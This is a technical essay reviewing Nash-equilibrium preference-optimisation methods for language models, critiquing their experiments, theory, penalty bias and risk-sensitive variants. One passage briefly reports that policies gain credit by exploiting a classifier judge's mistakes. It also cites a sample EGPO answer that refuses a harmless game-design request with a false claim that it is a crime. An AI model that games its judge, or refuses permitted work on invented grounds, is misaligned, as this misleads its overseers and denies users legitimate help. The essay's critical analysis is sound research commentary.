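EGPO did best against the reference and won every head-to-head comparison. But choosing the best of ten checkpoints and reporting the scores used to choose them tends to inflate every method's scores. The last epoch is a better test of last-iterate convergence. EGPO still leads there, but its advantage over Nash-MD falls from 4.5 percentage points to 2.3.

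EGPO's lead over magnetic preference optimisation is small enough to be chance. If all 1,000 comparisons were independent yes-or-no verdicts, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. Classifier probabilities vary less than such verdicts, but ten answers to one prompt aren't independent. The four comparisons between the two methods' checkpoints also share prompts and answers, so EGPO's four wins aren't independent evidence. With one training run per method, the experiment can't show how much the results would change with another random seed.

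Both online IPO methods use the current policy as the opponent, so comparing them mainly tests the effect of where the pairs come from. The method trained on nearly uniform pairs wins 58% to 59% of the time against the other, as one would expect if the policy otherwise learns too slowly about rare answers.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the large gap between the two versions of Nash-MD to the problems of inner optimisation. But the policy-gradient version also samples at a lower temperature and updates the probability of only one answer per comparison, which can make its gradient noisier. The gap is good evidence for the other version as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from inner optimisation.

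### An intransitive result?

Magnetic preference optimisation won 70% to 72% of comparisons against the reference, slightly below Nash-MD's 73%, but it beat Nash-MD in 51% to 54% of head-to-head comparisons. Zhou and colleagues describe these preferences as non-transitive.

Both methods beat the reference and one of them beats the other, so the results don't form a cycle. They could also be consistent with a reward. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the reference's answers all score 0, and Nash-MD's all score 1. The magnetic method's answers score 3 on 45% of prompts and 0 on the rest. Nash-MD then beats the reference 73% of the time and the magnetic method beats it 70% of the time, but the magnetic method beats Nash-MD 54% of the time.

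This happens because win rates level off near 100%. The magnetic method's very good answers raise its win rate only a little against the weak reference, but a lot against Nash-MD. The pattern is therefore compatible with a judge whose preferences between individual answers are transitive, but it shows that ranking policies by their win rate against a common baseline can wrongly predict which policy wins head to head.

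### What the judge rewards

Using a classifier as the true preference helps when testing algorithms, because the method can query exactly the preferences that determine its score. Zhou and colleagues stress that human annotators or a larger model could replace the classifier. The drawback of using a classifier is that a policy gets credit for exploiting its mistakes.

One of their sample answers illustrates the risk. The prompt asks how to design realistic escape methods for a game in which the player robs a convenience store. The EGPO model replies that designing such a game would be a crime with serious legal consequences, and suggests a puzzle game instead. Zhou and colleagues note that EGPO's answers explain the harm and offer a safe alternative, but this explanation is false. A classifier trained partly on safety data may well prefer this answer, but most people probably would not.

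### Tests with other models and judges

Calandriello and colleagues ran an earlier comparison on summaries of news articles. They trained a 770-million-parameter model using preferences from a 3-billion-parameter model, and evaluated the results with a different model, Google's PaLM 2. Online IPO, using pairs generated by the model itself, beat the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD 62% of the time. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, it won the same comparison 61% to 62% of the time, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one judge or one task.

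Online IPO also beat online direct preference optimisation 61% of the time and a reward-based policy 79% of the time. It won 51.5% of the time against IPO-MD, which draws both pairs and opponents from the mixture, a result indistinguishable from a tie. With three seeds per method, the standard deviation across contests was mostly between 2 and 4 points. Variation that large would be enough to hide EGPO's lead over magnetic preference optimisation.

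Calandriello and colleagues conclude that the two IPO methods are closer to a Nash optimum than the others. That is a claim about every possible rival, and beating five is weak support for it. They also tuned the penalty weight separately for each method. Methods with different penalty weights target different equilibria, so the comparison measures the quality of the final summaries, not how close each method came to a common target.

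Horwitz and colleagues retrained several of these methods on PKU-SafeRLHF with shared settings, mainly as baselines for risk-sensitive training. They compared each policy with eight opponents: the starting model at five temperatures and three models from other families. A policy won only if a judge preferred its answer and a separate model rated that answer as safer. The table gives win rates on the worst 12.5% of prompts, which can rank the methods differently from average win rates.

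| Method | Random prompts | Safety conflicts with helpfulness | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extragradient, retrained | 27.9% | 32.4% | 54.9% | 41.2% |
| Online IPO, retrained | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
| Nash-MD, retrained | 22.9% | 28.0% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Released EGPO model | 4.8% | 4.8% | 11.0% | 9.1% |

Extragradient beats Nash-MD in every column but trails online IPO in three of the four. Most of these differences are smaller than the reported spreads of 5 to 12 points, so the look-ahead step has no clear advantage here. The model that Zhou and colleagues released scores far below the retrained version of the same algorithm, so the starting model, judge and training settings evidently matter much more than which of these algorithms is used.

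The largest of these tests used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion parameters. Nan and colleagues compared INPO with their own method, DENPO, which adds a search for informative opponents and a term that keeps each policy near the previous one. Each run had three rounds of 20,000 prompts, and the table gives averages over three runs. Both benchmarks measure win rates on general requests, with GPT-4o mini as judge.

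| Method | Step size η | β | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 34.8% | 36.4% |
| INPO | 133 | 0.0025 | 53.7% | 50.8% |
| INPO | 267 | 0.0025 | 52.1% | 48.6% |
| INPO | 1,067 | 0.000625 | 30.2% | 17.7% |
| DENPO | 133 | 0.0025 | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| DENPO | 267 | 0.0025 | 52.6% | 53.1% |
| DENPO | 1,067 | 0.000625 | 58.3% | 55.1% |

At the default settings, the two methods perform about equally well. With the largest step and weakest penalty (lowest β), DENPO improves while INPO falls below the model it started from. Nan and colleagues take this as evidence that DENPO tolerates larger steps. However, doubling the step at the same β made little difference to either method, and INPO got much worse only when β was lowered too. Lowering β changes the target as well as how training approaches it, so INPO's decline may be partly because the target was too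 far from the reference.

The default settings are far from those in the convergence theorems. At β = 0.0025, the guarantee for mirror descent with constant steps allows a step of about 0.01, while the default was 133. That guarantee covers the worst possible preferences, and larger steps may be harmless for easier ones. Three rounds are also too few to reach the equilibrium. With two responses and exact updates from the reference, the default settings would move the log-odds only 70% of the way there.

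INPO improved greatly on the starting model in three rounds, which suggests that Nan and colleagues' own worst-case result for small β is not typical. The experiment doesn't test cyclic preferences, because the training feedback came from a reward model that gives each answer a single score.

### How networks depart from the theory

Zhou and colleagues approximated uniform sampling by drawing answers from the current policy at temperature 2, choosing each token from the ten most likely. At this temperature, a token that was 100 times as likely as another becomes only 10 times as likely. These ratios multiply over 64 tokens, so the distribution over whole answers is still far from uniform. Answers that need a token outside the top ten never appear in a pair, so the loss does not directly enforce the equilibrium condition for them.

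If each response had its own logit, uneven sampling would affect the speed of training but not its target, provided every response could appear. Shared weights remove this protection. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the network's weights. The gradient for the weights is

2JᵀΣ(ρ)z.

This can be zero even when the entries of z differ, because the network may be unable to correct one error without making another worse. The pair distribution then determines which errors count most, and so affects where training stops.

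Shared weights also change the path that the logits follow during training. A small gradient step changes the logits by a multiple of JJᵀΣ(ρ)z, so correcting the logit of one answer also changes the logits of answers that the network represents similarly. The update matches EGPO only if JJᵀ is proportional to the identity matrix, which is unrealistic for a language model. Zhou and colleagues also used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the gradient for each weight separately, and trained only low-rank additions to the original weights. Convergence with separate logits therefore doesn't guarantee that these models converge.

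### Did training reach the equilibrium?

A high win rate against the reference shows that training improved the policy according to the judge, but not that the policy reached the equilibrium. In the running example, a policy that always answers *a* beats the uniform reference more often than the equilibrium does. A method that moves the policy too far from the reference could therefore get a higher win rate than one that finds the equilibrium exactly.

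Head-to-head wins have the same weakness, since a policy that always answers *a* also beats the equilibrium policy. A loss is more informative if both policies' divergences from the reference are known, because the equilibrium policy beats every other policy that stays at least as close to the reference as it does. A policy that loses to a rival at least as close to the reference therefore can't be the equilibrium.

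The divergences would also allow a quick check of whether EGPO reached the equilibrium. The equilibrium's win rate against the reference is 1/2 plus β times the sum of the divergences in both directions. For a win rate of 77.4% at β = 0.1, that sum would need to average about 2.7 across prompts. A different sum would rule this out, but a match wouldn't prove it. The check would also require ordinary sampling from the model, whereas the evaluation excluded unlikely tokens.

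A stronger test would check whether the pairwise condition holds for new answers. One can compute h(y,y′) exactly from the two models and estimate the win rates of y and y′ by comparing each with many of the policy's own answers. The condition divides the difference between the win rates by β = 0.1, so an error of 0.02 in that difference becomes an error of 0.2 in the log-odds.

The standard measure of distance from equilibrium is the duality gap, which Cai and colleagues describe as a formal certificate of approximate alignment. Zhou and colleagues could compute it in simulations with ten responses, where a formula gives the best rival. For a language model, a developer would have to freeze the policy and train a rival against it, with the same penalty. If the rival's penalised payoff exceeds one half, the policy is not at equilibrium, and twice the excess is a lower bound on the duality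 gap. If the payoff does not exceed one half, the policy may be close to equilibrium, or the rival may not have been trained well enough to find a weakness.

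## Two costs of the target: penalty bias and hidden tails

Even if training reaches the equilibrium exactly, the policy can fall short in two ways. The penalty keeps it away from the Nash equilibrium of people's actual preferences, so another policy may beat it more than half the time. The equilibrium condition also uses only each response's average win rate, which can hide poor results against some opponents or among some people.

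### How large the bias can be

With a uniform reference, the general guarantee against rivals caps any rival's win rate against π* at

1/2 + β log|Y|.

With three responses and β = 0.1, the cap is 61.0%, but the best rival in the running example wins only 52.2% of the time. The cap rises with the number of responses. With 10^470 possible texts, log|Y| is about 1,082, so a cap of 51% would require β to be about 0.000009.

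For a language model, the bias can be much larger than in the running example because the reference is far from uniform. Suppose one response beats every other response 90% of the time, the others all tie with one another, and the reference gives the good response a probability of one in a million. Against any opponent, the good response's win rate is 0.4 higher than the others'. At β = 0.1, this multiplies its odds by e⁴, or about 55, so its probability is still only about 55 in a million. A policy that always gives the good response would beat this equilibrium almost 90% of the time. β would have to fall to about 0.029 for the equilibrium to give the good response half the time.

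### Weakening the penalty

A developer who wants the Nash equilibrium can choose a very small β. Zhou and colleagues prove that EGPO, their extragradient method, then gets as close as desired to the Nash equilibrium of the unpenalised game. They start from a uniform reference, assume exact win rates and set

β = ε/(4 log|Y|),

where ε is the duality gap they want in the original game. This gap is twice the best rival's excess over one half, so the cap above limits the penalised equilibrium's own gap to ε/2. The other ε/2 allows for training that stops before reaching the penalised equilibrium. Ignoring logarithms, the number of updates grows like 1/(ηε), or 1/ε for a fixed step size η.

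In the running example, a gap of 0.01 means that no rival wins more than 50.5% of the time. The formula gives β = 0.0023, and about 27,000 updates are enough at the largest step the theorem allows. A gap of 0.001 takes about 410,000 updates.

When win rates are noisy, a small β requires much more data. If each estimate averages n yes-or-no verdicts, the noise floor in EGPO's convergence theorem is about 22/n at β = 0.1 and about 970/n at β = 0.0023. The target is also stricter, because a gap of 0.01 allows a divergence of only about 0.00001 from the penalised equilibrium. Guaranteeing this with the theorem would take at least 77 million verdicts per win rate at every half-step. The bound is loose, and smaller steps would help, but 1/ε updates is a realistic estimate of the work required only if the preference matrix is already known.

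### Dropping the penalty

Chen and colleagues argue for removing the penalty altogether. Their algorithm, optimistic multiplicative weights, updates the logits as follows:

θ^(t+1/2) = θ^(t) + ηPπ^(t−1/2)

θ^(t+1) = θ^(t) + ηPπ^(t+1/2).

This resembles EGPO with β = 0, except that the look-ahead step reuses the win rates from the previous look-ahead policy, so each update needs one new set of win rates instead of two. The method is called "optimistic" because it uses the last opponent as a prediction of the next one, and "multiplicative" because adding to a logit multiplies a probability.

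The guess is enough to stop the circling. In the running example, η = 1.6 is just inside the theorem's limit. With this η, near the Nash equilibrium (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), ordinary mirror descent without a penalty multiplies the error by about 1.013 per update and spirals outwards, while the optimistic version multiplies it by about 0.987 and spirals inwards.

Chen and colleagues prove that the last policy converges linearly to a Nash equilibrium, provided η times the largest margin in P is below one half. The number of updates needed to reach a gap of ε then grows only like log(1/ε), but this rate begins after a burn-in phase. Early in training, the common responses may roughly balance one another while a rare response beats the mixture. The policy then hardly changes until the rare response's probability becomes noticeable. If that probability starts at one in a million and the response wins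 60% of the time against the mixture, this takes about 140 updates at η = 1. In rock-paper-scissors, starting near one pure strategy, progress went up and down during burn-in before settling into a nearly constant rate.

The length of the burn-in depends heavily on q, the smallest probability that the limiting equilibrium gives to any response. The bound contains a factor of 1/q⁶, which is about 47,000 in the running example, where q = 1/6, and 10¹² if q is 1%. An earlier analysis by Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues had a factor of |Y|^(4/q) instead, which is about 3 × 10¹¹ in the running example. It also required the equilibrium to be unique. Chen and colleagues believe their own bounds are still loose.

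### The full-support assumption

The proof assumes that some Nash equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. This is a strong assumption, because it implies that every response wins exactly half the time against any Nash policy, by the same argument used to show that the running example's Nash equilibrium is unique.

One clearly bad response is enough to violate this assumption. If we add a fourth answer to the running example, gibberish that loses to each of the others 99% of the time, it wins 1% of the time against the Nash policy instead of the required 50%. With two responses, the assumption holds only if people are exactly evenly split. Almost every preference matrix with an even number of responses violates it, because the assumption requires a policy against which every response wins exactly half the time, and the equations for such a policy usually have no solution.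 The assumption is false for a language model because its possible responses include every string of nonsense.

The algorithm may still converge when the full-support assumption fails. With two responses and p = 0.7, each update at η = 1 raises the log-odds of the better response by 0.2, so convergence is linear even though no full-support equilibrium exists. After 50 updates, the worse response has a probability of about 0.005%. However, Chen and colleagues cite a result that, in general zero-sum games, the method's last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly even when each player has only two actions.

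Their experiments used random games with ten responses, each with its own logit, and games with 100 responses and a small neural network. They built most of the games around known equilibria with full support. In the ten-response games, the duality gap of optimistic multiplicative weights fell linearly on every matrix, while the penalised methods stalled at a level that depended on β. Optimistic multiplicative weights also did better than the other methods with the network, though its gap was noisy. Three methods that solve an inner problem at each step failed to converge with ten inner steps and took 3 to 10 times as long to run.

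The penalised methods were bound to stall because they all used β = 0.001 and were judged on the unpenalised gap. Even a perfect solver would have kept whatever bias that β causes, and with ten responses the cap allows a gap of up to 0.0046. The experiments do show that the optimistic method works on small games, but Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to try it on a language model.

### What the penalty was doing

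Chen and colleagues' analysis uses exact win rates. When updates are noisy, an unpenalised method has nothing to pull the logits back. Suppose people are evenly split between two responses, and each update compares both with one random opponent at η = 0.1. After 10,000 updates the log-odds have typically drifted about 7 from where they started, enough to give one response 99.9% of the probability. With a penalty of β = 0.1, they stay within about 0.5 of the reference log-odds most of the time. The drift doesn't lower the policy's win rate here, since the responses are tied, but it replaces a varied policy with an arbitrary choice. Averaging more verdicts slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Even a perfect algorithm would be affected by the instability of the Nash equilibrium, which can change sharply when the estimated preferences are slightly wrong.

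The reference policy also has behaviours that a developer wants to keep but the comparisons may not measure, such as accuracy, readable formatting and caution on rare dangerous requests. Without a penalty, the starting policy can influence the result only when there are several Nash equilibria. If there is only one, these behaviours remain only to the extent that the judge rewards them.

The penalty can also help, as a variant of the earlier one-in-a-million example shows. Suppose the rare response is bad, but the judge wrongly prefers it to everything else 60% of the time. The Nash policy always gives that response, while the penalised equilibrium at β = 0.1 gives it 2.7 times in a million. The penalty has the same effect on a neglected good answer as on an overrated bad one, so its bias is worth accepting only if the developer trusts the reference more than the judge on responses that the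 reference rarely produces. For current judges and long texts, trusting the reference more seems safer.

### What an average conceals

Lowering β does not reduce the other cost, hidden tails. Suppose the opponent gives responses u and v equally often, and consider a steady response and an uneven one.

| Response | Win rate against u | Win rate against v | Average | Average over the worst half | Entropic risk, τ = 10 |
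|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Uneven | 95% | 25% | 60% | 25% | 31.9% |

The equilibrium condition treats the two responses identically because their average win rates are equal. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a risk measure, which gives bad outcomes more weight. They mainly use two. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. Entropic risk is

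−(1/τ) log E[exp(−τZ)],

where Z is the win rate against a randomly drawn opponent response. It approaches the ordinary average as τ goes to zero and the worst outcome as τ grows.

Against this opponent at β = 0.1, the best response under entropic risk with τ = 10 multiplies the reference odds of the steady answer over the uneven one by 17. Under CVaR over the worst half, it multiplies them by 33.

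A risk measure over opponents can miss harm to a minority of users, because each entry of P is already an average over people. Horwitz and colleagues motivate their work with this kind of tail, in which chatbots harmed a few vulnerable users while doing well on average. Suppose 60% of users always prefer a certain answer and 40% always reject it. Its win rate is 60% against every opponent, so a risk measure over opponents shows no variation.

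The framework can also apply a risk measure to groups of annotators, which would detect this case and change the equilibrium accordingly. It can apply one to prompts or to the response pairs used in training, but this changes only which errors training concentrates on, not each prompt's equilibrium.

### One policy is still enough

Write P_Rπ for the vector of risk-adjusted win rates against π. The condition keeps its form:

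θ* = θ_ref + P_Rπ*/β + C.

This is less obvious than it looks, because risk-averse players don't value the game as constant-sum. If a fair coin flip decides which player gets 1 and which gets 0, each player's CVaR over the worst half of outcomes is 0, even though their payoffs always add up to 1. Separate players would normally need separate policies, which for language models means training and storing two large networks.

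Both risk measures avoid this because adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk measure. For any response, the first player's outcomes are 1 minus the rates at which the opponent's responses beat it, and the second player's outcomes are the negatives of those rates. The two players' risk-adjusted values therefore differ by 1 for every response, and adding the same constant to every response's value doesn't change the policy. Both players again follow the same rule, so if the equilibrium is unique, they must use the same policy.

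Because of the same property, risk sometimes makes no difference. With two responses, y's win rate against any opponent response is y′'s win rate plus p − 1/2. Every risk measure with this property therefore moves the log-odds by (p − 1/2)/β, as the average does. More generally, risk over opponents affects the equilibrium only through the part of the game that a reward can't represent. If payoffs have the additive form f(y) + g(y′), every response has the same spread of outcomes and the equilibrium doesn't change.

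That part is large in the running example. With a uniform reference, β = 0.1 and entropic risk at τ = 5, the condition has a solution at about (0.385, 0.135, 0.480), compared with (0.437, 0.196, 0.366) for the average. The probability of response b falls because b wins only 20% of the time against a, while that of c rises because its win rates vary the least against this mix of opponents.

### Too much risk aversion

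The proof that the ordinary equilibrium is unique relied on (π − π′)ᵀP(π − π′) being zero. A risk measure isn't linear in the opponent's policy, so the corresponding term, (π − π′)ᵀ(P_Rπ − P_Rπ′), can be positive and work against the penalty. Horwitz and colleagues let λ̄ be the largest value of this term for small policy changes, relative to the squared length of the change. If

λ̄ < β/2,

the penalty dominates. The game then has one equilibrium, and with exact values extragradient converges to it linearly, with β − 2λ̄ in the rate where β used to be. Beyond the limit the guarantee disappears and the circling may return.

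The condition is strict. In the running example with entropic risk, λ̄ is at least 0.096 at τ = 1, so β would have to exceed 0.19. At τ = 5, β would have to exceed 1.8, which would leave the policy almost at the reference. An equilibrium can exist well outside the guaranteed range, as the solution at τ = 5 and β = 0.1 shows, but the theorem does not rule out a second one there. A developer who wants both the guarantee and more protection against bad outcomes must strengthen the penalty and accept more of the bias described earlier.

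### Estimating risk from a few opponents

A yes-or-no verdict against a random opponent is an unbiased estimate of a response's average win rate. Such verdicts can't distinguish the risks of the two responses in the table, because both win 60% of the comparisons. To estimate risk, an algorithm needs the win rate against each sampled opponent, either from a judge that outputs probabilities or from repeated comparisons with the same opponent.

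Even then, a small sample gives biased estimates. The natural method averages exp(−τZ) over m sampled opponents and puts the result into the entropic formula. Because the logarithm is concave, the estimate is too high on average. For the uneven response at τ = 10, the true value is 0.319, but the average estimate is 0.60 with one opponent, 0.46 with two and 0.329 with eight. With one opponent, the formula returns the response's win rate against that opponent, so the estimate includes no risk aversion.

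For larger samples the bias is approximately

Var(g)/(2τm E[g]²), where g = exp(−τZ).

The bias therefore shrinks like 1/m. More training doesn't remove it, because every update makes the same kind of error. With eight opponents, the remaining bias is 0.009, which shifts the response's target logit by 0.09 at β = 0.1.

Horwitz and colleagues correct this with a bias tracker. At each update, the algorithm estimates the bias from the same m opponents, using the formula above with sample values. It keeps a running average of these estimates,

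ξ ← (1 − γ)ξ + γb̂,

and subtracts ξ from the gradient. Here b̂ is the latest estimate, and γ is much larger than the policy's step size, so the tracker adjusts before the policy has moved far. The correction needs no extra samples and reduces the lasting bias from order 1/m to order 1/m². For CVaR, a different formula with an auxiliary threshold avoids the bias altogether.

In a simulated Bradley–Terry game with 15 samples per estimate, plain extragradient stopped improving at a squared error of about 10⁻⁴, while the tracked version reached about 2 × 10⁻⁶. This advantage had almost disappeared by 130 samples per estimate. With several hundred, the tracked version was slightly worse because it added noise while correcting a bias that was already negligible.

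### Results with language models

Horwitz and colleagues tested risk measures over opponents in the same PKU-SafeRLHF experiment used earlier to compare risk-neutral methods. The table again gives win rates on the worst 12.5% of prompts, where an answer wins only if it is both preferred and safer. The rows marked "average" are the risk-neutral runs from that comparison.

| Training | Random prompts | Safety conflicts with helpfulness | Severe harm | Mild harm |
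|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO, average | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
| Online IPO, entropic, τ = 5 | 30.8% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Online IPO, entropic, τ = 10 | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| Online IPO, CVaR, worst 25% | 36.8% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| Online IPO, CVaR, worst 12.5% | 30.8% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| Extragradient, average | 27.9% | 32.4% | 54.9% | 41.2% |
| Extragradient, entropic, τ = 5 | 36.8% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 44.5% |

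Entropic risk at τ = 10 improves on ordinary online IPO in every column, by 10 points on random prompts and by 3 to 7 elsewhere. It does not seem to reduce average performance. On random prompts, this policy beat the starting model 82.2% of the time. Its safety win rates were 1 to 3 points above those of the risk-neutral version, and the judge preferred its answers at least as often. Its answers to the same prompt also varied less in quality.

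Horwitz and colleagues call the results "unambiguous", which is too strong. Most of the reported ranges overlap, and with 100 evaluation samples, the worst 12.5% is only about a dozen. On the worst quarter of prompts, τ = 10 gains 5.0 points on average over the four sets, while the other risk-trained policies gain between 0.2 and 2.0. The other three risk settings for online IPO all do slightly worse than the ordinary version on both kinds of harmful prompt. Picking the best of several settings after seeing the scores makes the method look better than a developer should expect from a new run.

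The baselines may also have had noisier training. The table's risk-neutral runs are labelled k = 1, which suggests one sampled opponent per estimate, whereas a risk measure needs several to have any effect. If so, some of the gain could come from better win-rate estimates. A fair test would give both versions the same number of opponents. Horwitz and colleagues do report that the τ = 10 policy's answers varied less than those of risk-neutral runs with eight opponents.

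The tail penalised in training also differs from the tail measured in evaluation. The risk measure penalised responses that did badly against some opponents on a given prompt, while the table measures performance on the worst prompts, pooled over opponents. The theory doesn't predict an improvement on those prompts. It also gives little assurance at these settings, because the bound on learning from a fixed dataset contains a factor of e^(4τ), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ at τ = 10. Variants that applied risk to groups of prompts by severity of harm, which is closer to what the table measures, did better than the risk-neutral runs on the harmful prompts but worse than the best policies trained with risk over opponents.
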